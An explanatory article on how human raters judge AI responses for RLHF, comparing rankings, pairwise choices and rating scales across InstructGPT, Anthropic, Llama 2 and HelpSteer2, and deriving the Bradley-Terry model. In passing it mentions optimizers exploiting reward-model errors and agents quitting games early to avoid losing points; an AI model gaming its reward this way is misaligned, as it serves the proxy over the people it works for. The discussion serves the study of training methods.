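# Rankings, pairwise choices and rating scales for judging whether an AI response met the user's intent

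## What are raters asked to judge, and what is the answer used for?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behavior from people who judge their responses. These raters, whom a company pays or invites to do the work, read a user's request and one or more responses to it. They then record how well each response did what the user wanted, including what the user left unsaid. This record is an intent judgment. Raters can rank several responses, choose between two, choose between two and note how much better the winner is, or score each response on its own. The format affects how hard the rater's job is and how much a training algorithm can learn from the answer.

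### From a prompt to a trained assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next word of text, mostly from the internet. At this stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model of this kind. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with an executive order, an online gambling law and a remark about the calendar of 2009.

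Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known remedy. Most later versions descend from InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built on top of the language model GPT-3. The order of work is roughly this:

1. Raters write good responses to a set of prompts (a prompt is whatever the user typed), and the developers train the model to imitate them.
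2. The model writes several responses to each of a further set of prompts. It picks its words partly at random, so one prompt yields different responses. Raters judge them.
3. The developers use those judgments to train a reward model. This is a second model that takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, higher for responses that raters would prefer.
4. The assistant writes fresh responses, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

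The reward model scores responses in place of raters, who are too slow to score them all. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 raters, and their last training step ran for 256,000 episodes, each with a new response to score. The model returns a single number because the algorithm needs one to maximize. That number only approximates what raters think, and an algorithm that optimizes hard for an approximation tends to exploit its errors. The team therefore also penalized the assistant for drifting too far from the version that had imitated the raters' own writing.

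The method worked well enough to set the pattern for the industry. Raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

The recipe has since become one part of a longer process. According to Lambert, developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the answer, such as mathematics, and use human preferences mostly to shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Some methods, the best known being Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but they still need someone to judge which response was better.

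Companies still employ people for this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's paid workers. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on material from users, human trainers and researchers. People working with OpenAI also read ChatGPT conversations to improve its models, according to WKNO's *OpenAI's effort to use human reviewers to evaluate ChatGPT raises privacy questions* (2026).

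### Why people do the judging

Take a user who pastes a long email and writes "make this shorter". The model produces four responses:

- A trims the email and keeps everything that matters.
- B trims it further but drops the deadline.
- C gives advice on writing short emails.
- D returns the email almost unchanged.

A program could rank the responses by word count, shortest first. Suppose the email has 400 words, A has 150, B has 90, C has 60 and D has 390. The program would put C first, although C only gives advice and doesn't edit the email, and it would rank an empty message above all four. A programmer could add requirements, such as keeping every date and name, but the new rule would have other flaws. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects failures of this kind from simpler settings, including agents that quit a game early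 to avoid losing points.

A few lines of code can check whether a response followed some instructions. Lambert's example in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, is a request for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. For "Make this shorter", code can check only the length, which matters least. Whether the shorter email still does its job depends on who will read it and what they need from it. No one has a formula for judging that, but a person usually can. Lambert adds that telling a good response from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, so a rater can give useful feedback on an email that he or she could not have edited well.

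Other AI models also often do the judging. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) attributes this largely to money and time, since hiring raters costs too much for most researchers. It is not public how much of the feedback behind the newest assistants comes from people and how much from AI. AI judges answer in the same formats as people.

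Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to infer the intent of whoever wrote the prompt, and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. The raters had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess and could be wrong. Under the written instructions for the final evaluations, it counts as helpful to answer "the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". The instructions also warn against rambling and against inventing context, such as an excuse for missing a meeting in a reply to someone's email. In borderline cases, raters are to consider which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who is trying to help them. A rater who follows these instructions marks B down for losing the deadline, even though the user in the example never wrote "keep the deadline".

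Instructions also determine which aim raters put first when two conflict. The team's raters prioritized helpfulness to the user during training data collection, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same judgment, "A is better than B", therefore meant somewhat different things in the two phases.

### Four ways to record the judgment

In a ranking, the rater orders three or more responses to one prompt from best to worst. In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two responses and picks the better one. A choice with preference strength adds a graded label, such as "slightly" or "significantly" better. An absolute rating scores one response on a fixed scale, so the rater does not have to choose between responses. A careful rater might record the following for the shortened email.

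| Format | What the rater sees | What the rater records |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A, B, C and D together | A, then B, then C, then D |
| Pairwise choice | A and B | A is better |
| Choice with strength | A and B | A is slightly better |
| Absolute rating, 1 to 5 | One response at a time | A: 5, B: 4, C: 2, D: 1 |

The ranking of four responses contains six pairwise choices: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. The single pairwise choice contains only one of these and leaves out C and D. If the rater also records the strength of each preference, they can mark A as slightly better than B and significantly better than D, which separates a near miss from a failure. Without strength, a pairwise choice would record both preferences the same way.

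Developers usually use a single row of options to record both which response a rater prefers and how strongly. Lambert shows a five-point version that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point version, where the even number of points rules out a tie. He notes that some early projects collected all eight levels but reduced them to a plain choice before training, so the reward model did not learn from the strength of the preference.

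A Likert scale is an ordered set of answer categories, commonly 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. It comes from psychological questionnaires in which people mark how far they agree with a statement. Machine-learning papers use the name for two different things. Ouyang and colleagues use it for an absolute rating of one response from 1 to 7, while Lambert uses it for the row of options that compares two responses. A "2" may therefore mean that a response is poor or that response A is somewhat better than response B, depending on the paper.

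### Order and distance

Ordinal data give only an order, while cardinal data also give the size of the differences. In a race, the finishing order is ordinal and the finishing times are cardinal.

Rankings and pairwise choices are ordinal. Preference strength adds some information about the size of differences, because "significantly" marks a bigger difference than "slightly", but it doesn't show how many times bigger. It is unclear whether absolute ratings should be treated as cardinal, even though they are numbers and can be subtracted. In the table, the step from B to A and the step from D to C are both one point, but the rater may not have seen them as equal. A stricter rater with the same opinions might give 4, 3, 1 and 1, and the difference between C and D would disappear.

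This would be a technicality if training needed only the order. It needs more. To see why, give each response a latent score, an unobserved number for quality that a statistical model assumes to lie behind the rater's answers:

| Response | Latent score |
|---|---|
| A | 1.5 |
| B | 1.0 |
| C | 0 |
| D | -1 |

These four numbers are invented for illustration, and the later calculations use them too. The score gap is the difference between two of them, such as 0.5 between A and B, 1.0 between B and C, or 2.5 between A and D.

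Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score. If responses A, C and D score 1.5, 0 and -1, an assistant that gives A half the time and D half the time averages 0.25, which beats an assistant that always gives C. If D scores -2 instead, the first assistant averages -0.25 and the one that always gives C wins. The ranking is A, B, C, D in both cases, so a rater who supplies only the ranking has not said which assistant is better, but the training algorithm still has to treat one as better.

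Reward models trained on ordinal answers get the missing distances from a statistical assumption, usually the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. The model uses only this difference, so adding ten to all four scores changes none of its predictions, and C's score of 0 does not mean "neutral" or "acceptable". Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero themselves, by shifting the scores so that the responses their raters had written averaged 0.

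### What can differ between formats

Four things matter in a comparison of the formats, and they pull in different directions.

Noise is variation in raters' answers when the responses stay the same. The usual measure is the agreement rate, which is how often two raters give the same answer to the same question. Nearly everyone will put A above D. Comparing A with B is harder, partly because B's fault is an omission. A rater who skims the original email will not notice that B left out the deadline and will see only a tidier message. Kaufmann and colleagues report that comparisons suffer less from bias and inconsistency than absolute ratings do. Their explanation is that a rater scoring a single response has only their own sense of the scale to go by.

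Information is how much a reward model can learn from one judgment, and it has to be weighed against the effort the judgment takes. Jiang and colleagues consider relative formats easier to collect but less informative than absolute ones. The two surveys disagree about rankings. Jiang and colleagues call a ranking about as easy to collect as a pairwise choice, while Kaufmann and colleagues say it puts a heavier mental burden on the rater. Both could be right, depending on the task. A rater who has already read a long email can judge a third and fourth version of it with fairly little extra effort, but would find it harder to keep nine long responses in mind at once.

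Turning answers into scores requires modeling assumptions. Training a regression reward model, which predicts an absolute rating directly, assumes that a 4 means the same thing from every rater. Pairwise choices avoid that assumption, but they require a model such as Bradley-Terry to estimate how far apart the responses' scores are.

Finally, a rater who prefers one response may not think it is good. Suppose the model had produced only C and D. The rater would choose C, meaning only that it was less bad, but training would then push the assistant toward giving advice that the user did not ask for. Lambert makes the general point that the preferred response is often not correct, just better than the one it was compared with. Absolute ratings of 2 and 1 would have recorded that both responses failed.

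## What did InstructGPT, Anthropic, Llama 2 and rating-based data sets collect?

Developers have usually collected more data than they trained on. In the best-documented projects, raters judged the same responses in several ways, and the team trained the reward model on only some of those judgments. People call InstructGPT's data "rankings" and Anthropic's "binary choices", but those names describe the training data better than the raters' work.

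### Pairs of summaries

InstructGPT's way of collecting judgments grew out of an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. Each post came with a summary by its own author, and several models wrote others. A rater read the post and two of the summaries, picked the better one, and marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. The raters made 64,832 comparisons, and most pairs went to a single rater because the team wanted as many labeled pairs as possible.

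*Learning to summarize from human feedback* justifies using comparisons instead of 1-to-7 scores in one sentence of a footnote, which cites recent work. Its appendix covers the raters' confidence marks in more detail. For each rater, the team found the confidence level above which they expected that rater to agree with the researchers 80% of the time. They used only answers above that level to choose between reward models, but trained on all the answers. Low-confidence answers improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but leaving them out made it worse.

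The team went back to scores to evaluate the finished models. Raters rated each summary from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The instructions defined only a few points on each scale, usually 1, 4 and 7. For accuracy, a summary with any statement, however minor, that was absent from the post could get at most 5, while 7 meant no incorrect statements. It's unclear what a 6 would mean under these rules, and the team told confused raters to check the FAQ.

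### InstructGPT: scores first, then a ranking

InstructGPT had a much wider range of tasks than summaries, and OpenAI changed the protocol. For the reward model's training data it worked like this:

1. Someone wrote a prompt. Customers of OpenAI's programming interface wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 training prompts, about 80%, and raters wrote the other 6,623. OpenAI removed personal information and near-duplicates from the customers' prompts and took no more than about 200 from any one organization.
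2. Models wrote between four and nine responses to the prompt.
3. A rater looked at the responses one at a time. Each got a score from 1 to 7 for overall quality and a set of yes/no answers, for example on whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice.
4. On a further page, the rater sorted all the responses from best to worst. Two responses could share a place, and OpenAI encouraged this where they seemed about equally good.
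5. OpenAI split the ranking into pairs and threw away the tied ones.

The main text of the paper presents the 1-to-7 score as part of the final evaluation, so step 3 is easy to miss. The appendix has screenshots of the interface that all the raters used, with the scoring page before the ranking page. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what AI companies have published about their training data, Chalkidis (2025) interprets this as the procedure for the training data too. That is probably right, although Ouyang and colleagues changed the questions during the project, so not every prompt has every label.

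Step 5 loses information, as the four shortened emails show. A rater might score A at 6, B at 5, and both C and D at 2, then tie C with D in the ranking. The reward model is trained on five pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D. The rater recorded that two responses were good and two had failed, but the pairs don't include that information. OpenAI had a ranking and a rough measure of the distance between responses, both from the same rater on the same responses, but trained only on the ranking.

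Chalkidis found no sign that the yes/no labels were used in training either. OpenAI did use them for evaluation, for instance to report that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should come from the prompt.

OpenAI said it used rankings for speed. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so a rater who has read one prompt can supply many comparisons. Before hiring raters, OpenAI had candidates rank responses and looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers' rankings.

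In his survey, Chalkidis mistakenly counts about 41,000 prompts, training and validation together, as preference data from OpenAI's customers, and wonders how untrained customers could have made the comparisons. Hired raters almost certainly made them. Ouyang and colleagues describe the judgments as their hired raters' rankings, and their dataset table lists customers as the source of the prompts.

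A separate test for toxic language also asked for scores first and a ranking last. Raters scored how plausibly each output continued the input, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (excellent). In an example later in the instructions, however, a 2 counts as "plausible", probably because the example was written for an earlier, shorter scale. Raters who noticed would have had to guess which scale OpenAI meant. The ranking instructions avoided this problem because they had no scores to define.

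### Anthropic: choices inside a conversation

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its data. The largest difference from OpenAI's method is that the rater was talking to the model.

1. The rater wrote a message asking for help with any task that text can handle.
2. Two responses appeared. They could come from the same model or from two different ones.
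3. The rater chose the more helpful and honest response by pressing one of a row of buttons that ran from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other.
4. The conversation continued from the chosen response, and the rater wrote the next message.

Anthropic's raters made about four comparisons per conversation. They used the eight-point row of buttons that Lambert shows, which has four degrees of preference in each direction and no button for a tie. Anthropic told them to press one of the small buttons in the middle if the two responses were equally helpful or unhelpful, "and especially if both have serious problems".

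Anthropic then deleted every comparison with the weakest of the four grades and treated the rest as equal binary choices. Its data are therefore binary, although the raters also graded how strong each preference was.

The filter also removed pairs that raters had marked with a middle button because both responses were bad, as the instructions asked. If a rater does this for C and D, the two failed responses to the email request, the pair never reaches the reward model, so the assistant is not pushed toward C. This is a simple fix for a real weakness of pairwise choices, but it depends on raters remembering one line in a long set of instructions, and it discards the fact that both responses were bad. It also seems to conflict with the OpenAI summary project, where unsure answers were worth keeping. The two results may be compatible, since Anthropic's middle buttons collected two different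 answers, "I can't tell" and "these are both bad".

The helpfulness comparisons came in three batches:

- 44,000 on responses from an early assistant that had not yet learned from human preferences
- 52,000 on responses that had already passed a filter, in which the model wrote several candidates (usually 16) and a reward model trained on the first batch scored them
- 22,000 on responses from assistants that had gone through reinforcement learning, with a new version roughly every week for about five weeks

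Each batch showed raters better responses than the last. This gave the reward model examples of good answers to learn from, but it also made rating harder, because two good answers are more difficult to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

During the third batch, Anthropic also let some raters rewrite one of the responses. When they did, Anthropic recorded the edited version as preferred to the original, in place of the rater's choice. This affected less than 10% of that batch.

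Another 44,000 comparisons concern harm. Raters used nearly the same interface, but they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the *more harmful* response instead of the better one, so that the conversation would keep getting worse and expose more failures. Bai and colleagues came to think that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have raters choose the better response.

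Anthropic gave its raters looser criteria than OpenAI did, mostly letting them decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. It picked its roughly 30 regular raters by how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations were. It did not select them for agreement with the researchers, and that agreement turned out lower than in OpenAI's projects.

### Llama 2: a forced choice and a strength

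Meta combined parts of both approaches for Llama 2, the family of assistants it released in 2023. As at Anthropic, the rater wrote the prompt and saw two responses. Meta generated them with two versions of the model and different randomness settings so that they would not be too alike. The rater chose one and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The last label worked like a tie, except that the rater still had to choose a response.

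Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2, covering both helpfulness and safety, nearly nine times the roughly 162,000 in Anthropic's two data sets. The comparisons arrived in weekly batches, 14 by Lambert's count, and Meta kept replacing the model that wrote the responses. A reward model becomes less accurate when the assistant's responses differ from those it was trained on, so each new version of the assistant needed new comparisons.

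Meta preferred comparing two responses to ranking more, mainly because pairs allow more varied prompts. OpenAI had preferred rankings because they were faster. These reasons don't conflict, because the companies wanted different things from the same rating time. A rater with time to read 18 responses could rank nine for each of two prompts, producing 72 pairs, or compare two for each of nine prompts, producing nine pairs. Neither company backed its reason by measuring what an hour of rating produces under each method, so the published record doesn't settle who was right.

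Response length may also have mattered. The average response in Meta's data had about 234 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), against 88 in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 35 in OpenAI's summaries. Ranking nine of Meta's responses would have required people to read over 2,000 tokens and keep them all in mind.

For safety comparisons, Meta added a label that the other projects lacked. Each pair went into one of three groups: only the preferred response was safe (18%), both were safe (47%), or both were unsafe (35%). Meta left out pairs in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Without the label, the rater's choice would not have shown that the preferred response in the third group was unsafe. Many of the prompts were deliberate attempts to get a bad answer, so the share of pairs with two unsafe responses should be much lower for ordinary requests.

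Of these pairwise projects, only Meta's also used the preference strengths in training. Its margin loss required a larger score gap where the preference was stronger.

Meta also combined its own data with public data sets, including Anthropic's conversations, OpenAI's summaries and votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. People had made these judgments under different instructions and with different interfaces, but Meta could use them all in one training run because they can all be converted to pairs in which one text was preferred to another. Scores on different scales are harder to combine, which may be part of why the pairwise format spread.

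### Scores for each response

Some developers trained on absolute ratings. Bai and colleagues name Google's dialogue model LaMDA as a contemporary project that collected ratings rather than comparisons. Google trained LaMDA on labeled examples, without reinforcement learning.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 is a later and better-documented case. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, set out the protocol in detail:

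1. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations. NVIDIA kept only the users' side. It removed prompts in languages other than English and prompts with computer code, because its raters could not be expected to judge them.
2. Each prompt got two responses from different sources, mostly NVIDIA's own models. People wrote about 6% of the responses. An earlier version of the data set had four responses per prompt, and the team cut this to two to make the rater's job easier.
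3. At least three raters scored both responses, one after the other, on five qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each scale had five points, from 0 to 4.
4. If the raters' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more raters joined. The team kept the three sets of scores that agreed best.
5. If the scores for either response still differed by more than two points, the team dropped the prompt. This removed about 10% of the samples.

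Across all their checks, NVIDIA and its contractor discarded about half of what the raters produced. None of the pairwise projects reported discarding as large a share. The checks removed careless work but also real differences of opinion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they set the limit on disagreement at two points because raters can differ in taste without misunderstanding the task. Keeping the three closest raters out of five also raises the measured agreement whether or not the scores are any better.

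In step 3, raters scored the two responses in sequence so that the scores would reflect the comparison. If one response was much better, its helpfulness score should be much higher. The scores are absolute ratings in form, but part of their quality comes from a comparison that the data set does not record. NVIDIA later collected explicit preferences as well, in a follow-up called HelpSteer2-Preference.

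Five scores per response also create a problem that a single choice does not. Someone has to combine them into one reward, and so decide how much each quality counts. For its largest reward model, NVIDIA used this weighted sum:

| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | -0.33 |

The team found these weights by searching for the combination that scored best on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The weight on correctness, more than twice that on helpfulness, therefore reflects what scores well on that test rather than raters' views of which matters more. The weights made little difference, since using the helpfulness score alone lowered the result by only about 1%. The five scales gave much less information than five independent measurements would, because helpfulness and correctness were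 almost the same measurement (their correlation was 0.94) and coherence, which averaged 3.64 out of 4, separated few responses.

### The published sizes count different things

OpenAI reported InstructGPT's size in prompts. Anthropic and Meta reported pairs, and NVIDIA reported scored responses. The table converts each figure to pairs.

| Data set | Published size | Pairs it contains |
|---|---|---|
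| OpenAI summaries | 64,832 pairs | 64,832 |
| InstructGPT, training | 33,207 ranked prompts | 199,242 to 1,195,452, minus ties |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | about 118,000 pairs | about 118,000 |
| Llama 2 | 1,418,091 pairs | 1,418,091 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,362 scored responses | at most 10,681 |

The range for InstructGPT is wide because the number of responses per prompt varied from four to nine. Ouyang and colleagues say that the pairs outnumber the prompts by an order of magnitude, which suggests a few hundred thousand pairs. HelpSteer2 has far fewer pairs, but its raters evaluated responses about 64,000 times in total, giving five scores each time.

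More pairs did not guarantee a better reward model. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on several data sets and tested the results on RewardBench. The model scored 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2 and 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's data, which has more than ten times as many pairs. This doesn't show that the rating format made the difference, because HelpSteer2 also had responses from newer models and several raters for each response. Wang and colleagues also used the same training settings for every data set, with a method built for HelpSteer's scores.

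### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Most of what is public about these formats dates from 2020 to 2024. Chalkidis put the same ten questions to the documentation of six model families from five companies, in a survey last updated in September 2025. On the format of human judgments, the answers come to this:

- OpenAI briefly described InstructGPT's procedure again for GPT-4 in 2023. Chalkidis found no further detail for later models, including GPT-5.
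- Anthropic wrote of Claude 3 and Claude 4 that paid workers select preferred model outputs and evaluate outputs against a range of criteria. It gave no number of responses and no scale.
- Google said that raters of the first Gemini gave both relative preferences and feedback on individual responses. For Gemma, its family of openly available models, it reported pairs and a Bradley-Terry reward model. It published no sizes for either.
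- Meta added an editing step for Llama 3 in 2024. Raters could improve the response they had chosen, so some of the data are rankings of three: edited, chosen, rejected. For Llama 4, in 2025, it mentioned only a mix of human and synthetic data.
- Alibaba's raters ranked several responses for Qwen 2 in 2024. For Qwen 3, in 2025, the company described the goals of preference training and no protocol.

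The editing step is a larger-scale version of Anthropic's 2022 option. It lets the rater write something better than either response, which partly answers the complaint that the winner of a pairwise comparison may still be poor. The survey does not cover DeepSeek or Moonshot's Kimi models.

The published information for 2026 is no more complete. Anthropic's system card from this year uses the phrase "preference selection", which could mean a choice between two responses or among five. Lambert, writing in 2026, knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it. The largest recent releases for language models are NVIDIA's, including HelpSteer3-Preference. Companies publish little partly because they usually buy judgments from specialist vendors, whose standard terms, according to Lambert, often forbid publication.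 A small contract costs around $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches.

The best evidence about current practice comes from Lambert, a practitioner, who reports that developers usually train on the order of responses, most often from graded comparisons, and often use scores as supplementary labels. Projects that start from scores can turn them into pairs by matching the top-rated response with a random lower-rated one. UltraFeedback, a public data set with ratings from an AI model, was converted this way.

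Products now also collect judgments from users. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses and lets the user pick one. Arena, a public comparison site, does the same but includes a button for ties. Many chat products have thumbs up and thumbs down buttons, which amount to an absolute rating with two categories. Lambert says the application determines whether such clicks train later models or only help the developer compare existing ones.

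## How does the Bradley-Terry model turn choices into scores?

Whatever rating interface they used, most of the projects above ended up with pairs of responses and a record of which one the rater preferred in each. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response. The Bradley-Terry model links these choices to scores, and the reward model is trained to give scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

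### Noisy impressions

The idea comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone set out to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always choose the same one. He concluded that each look at a specimen produces an impression, which fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person chooses whichever specimen made the higher impression. The closer the two typical values are, the more often the choice changes. The share of times each specimen is chosen therefore shows how far apart the typical values are, although nobody can observe an impression.

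In the shortened emails example, A has a latent score of 1.5 and B has 1.0. The same rater may notice B's missing deadline on one reading and overlook it on another. A wins more often, but not always.

How much more often depends on the shape of the noise. Thurstone used the normal curve. In 1952 the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry proposed a simpler formula. They gave each item a positive number, its worth, and set the probability of choosing A over B equal to A's share of the two worths:

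P(A over B) = worth of A / (worth of A + worth of B)

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with what seems to be the earliest version of the model, a 1929 method for rating chess players.

To get from worths to scores, write each worth as exp(score), which is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the score. A worth has to be positive, but a score can be any number. Call the two scores a and b. As Lambert shows in *Reward Modeling*, another chapter of his textbook, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(a) leaves only the score gap:

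P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the score gap. For A and B the gap is 0.5, so the function gives 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)) = 1/1.61, or 62%. The other pairs work the same way.

| Pair | Score gap | Predicted share who choose the first response |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 62% |
| B and C | 1.0 | 73% |
| C and D | 1.0 | 73% |
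| A and C | 1.5 | 82% |
| B and D | 2.0 | 88% |
| A and D | 2.5 | 92% |

Chess ratings use the same curve with different units. Bai and colleagues multiply a score gap by 174 to convert it to Elo points, the chess unit, so A's lead over D is about 435 points.

Bradley and Terry's formula fits Thurstone's picture exactly if the noise in each impression follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The proof is short:

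1. The chance that Gumbel noise falls below a value t is exp(−exp(−t)). The chance that B's impression falls below some value x is therefore exp(−exp(b − x)).
2. The probability density of A's impression at x is exp(a − x) × exp(−exp(a − x)).
3. A wins if its impression lands at x and B's falls below x. Multiplying the two expressions gives exp(a − x) × exp(−(exp(a) + exp(b)) × exp(−x)).
4. Adding this up over all values of x, with u in place of exp(−x), gives the integral of exp(a) × exp(−(exp(a) + exp(b)) × u) for u from zero to infinity. That integral equals exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

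*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly derives the Bradley-Terry formula for reward models, as a special case of the rule that the response with the higher noisy score wins.

### From choices to a training loss

The loss for one pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log(logistic(score of chosen response − score of rejected response))

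A choice adds little to the loss when the model gave it a high probability. With the scores above, picking A over B adds 0.47, and picking B over A adds 0.97. Picking A over D adds only 0.08, while picking D over A adds 2.58.

Training moves the scores to reduce this loss. Each choice pushes the chosen response's score up and the other one's down, with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice. Suppose the model gives A a 0.62 probability of being chosen over B, and 62 of 100 raters choose A. The 62 votes for A widen the gap with a total force of 62 × 0.38, and the 38 votes for B narrow it with a total force of 38 × 0.62. These forces are equal, so the gap stays where it is. At any other gap one side would be stronger, so the scores settle where the predicted share matches the observed share.

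That account needs 100 raters for one pair, but real projects rarely have that many. As Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond the Binary*, usually one person judges each pair. If that person chooses A, there is no vote for B to limit the gap between the two scores, so the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. Bradley describes the same problem in small taste tests, where a product that lost every comparison could get an estimated worth of zero.

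Reward models mostly avoid this problem because one network scores every response. Its training data may hold thousands of pairs like A and B, in which one message is complete and the other is shorter but leaves something out. The network can't easily give A and B an enormous gap without also widening the gaps in all those pairs, and in some of them the rater preferred the shorter message. Nobody has measured a frequency for this pair, so the 62% is a frequency across pairs that the network treats as alike. A network that memorized each pair separately would lose this protection, which Lambert reports is why developers usually make only one pass through the data.

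The inferred frequencies match people's estimates better for some prompts than for others. Padmakumar and colleagues took 150 pairs from six data sets and asked three people to estimate, for each pair, how many people out of ten would prefer each response. They compared the average estimate with the prediction of a popular public reward model. The correlation was 0.80 for the 44 prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for the 106 prompts with several valid answers. The study is small and relies on three people's estimates of what a crowd would prefer, but the result makes sense, because one vote is better evidence of what others would choose when one response is wrong than when the choice is a matter of taste.

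### A separate zero for every prompt

Only the gaps between scores matter, so the scores have no fixed zero. Bradley and Terry handled this by making the worths add up to one. The problem is larger for a reward model, because the scores for each prompt include their own unknown constant.

Bradley's rule for taste tests is that the comparisons must be connected, meaning that the products can't split into two groups with no comparison between them. One of his examples has 372 choices among four versions of a product, but no one compared the third version with the fourth. The model could still score them on the same scale because people had compared each of them with the first two. The fitted scores imply that people would choose the third over the fourth about three times in five.

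No such chain of comparisons links responses to different prompts, because raters compare emails with emails and poems with poems. Suppose a second user asked for a birthday poem and the model wrote four dreadful ones. If raters chose among the poems in the same proportions as among the emails, scores of 1.5, 1.0, 0 and −1 would fit the poems perfectly, and so would 101.5, 101, 100 and 99. Choices within prompts can't show whether the best poem is as good as the best email, or whether any of the poems is acceptable, and more data of the same kind would not help.

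In practice, the network gives every prompt some overall score level, which may be sensible if the network generalizes well, but the raters' choices provide no check on it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

This matters less in reinforcement learning, because the assistant does not pick its prompts and only has to find the better responses to the ones it gets. It causes errors when someone compares scores across prompts, for example by sorting a week of conversations by reward to find the assistant's worst failures. Bai and colleagues avoided this mistake when they tested their reward model for gender bias by comparing the gaps between scores for matched sentences, because the scores themselves were "not directly meaningful".

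### The assumptions, and how raters break them

The formula is exact only under these conditions.

| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| One number captures a response's quality | Raters judge A against B on completeness, but B against C on whether it did the task at all |
| The noise is logistic | Raters pick a far worse response much more or much less often than the curve predicts |
| The order is consistent | Most raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A |
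| Judgments are independent | A few people supply most of the choices |
| Other options make no difference | A third response on the screen changes the odds between A and B |
| All raters share one scale | Some raters want brevity and others want every detail |

The model gives each response a single score. Four responses form six pairs, but four scores contain only three independent gaps, so three of the percentages in the earlier table follow from the other three. If 62% choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, the odds are 1.65 to 1 and 2.72 to 1. Under the model, the odds of A over C must be their product, 4.48 to 1, or 82%. Bradley tested this assumption by comparing the model's fit with the fit of a separate probability for every pair. The model passed on his 372 taste-test choices, and in his experience it usually fitted food and consumer tests well. When it failed, one product often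 had a characteristic that the others lacked. C differs from the other responses in this way because it gives advice and leaves the email unchanged.

Near-copies cause a different failure. In 1960, the economist Gerard Debreu gave the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener can easily say which recording is better, but choosing between either one and a different piece is a matter of taste. Likewise, nearly everyone would choose response A over a copy of A with a typo, yet both would do about as well against a different response, C. A model that gives each response a single score can't produce both results.

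Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this effect in 1.8 million votes from Arena, the public comparison site. Before looking at the votes, they labeled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two models from one company, or unrelated. They then fitted a separate multiplier on the score gap for each label. Relative to unrelated models, the multiplier was 1.37 for versions, 1.26 for sizes and 1.12 for models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A newer and much smaller set of votes showed weaker effects in the same direction.

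Thurstone's equation allowed for this with a term for the correlation between two impressions in the same judgment, which he treated as constant because the problem was otherwise unsolvable. When two impressions rise and fall together, some of their noise cancels in the comparison, so the better response wins more often. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that the factor of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.47.

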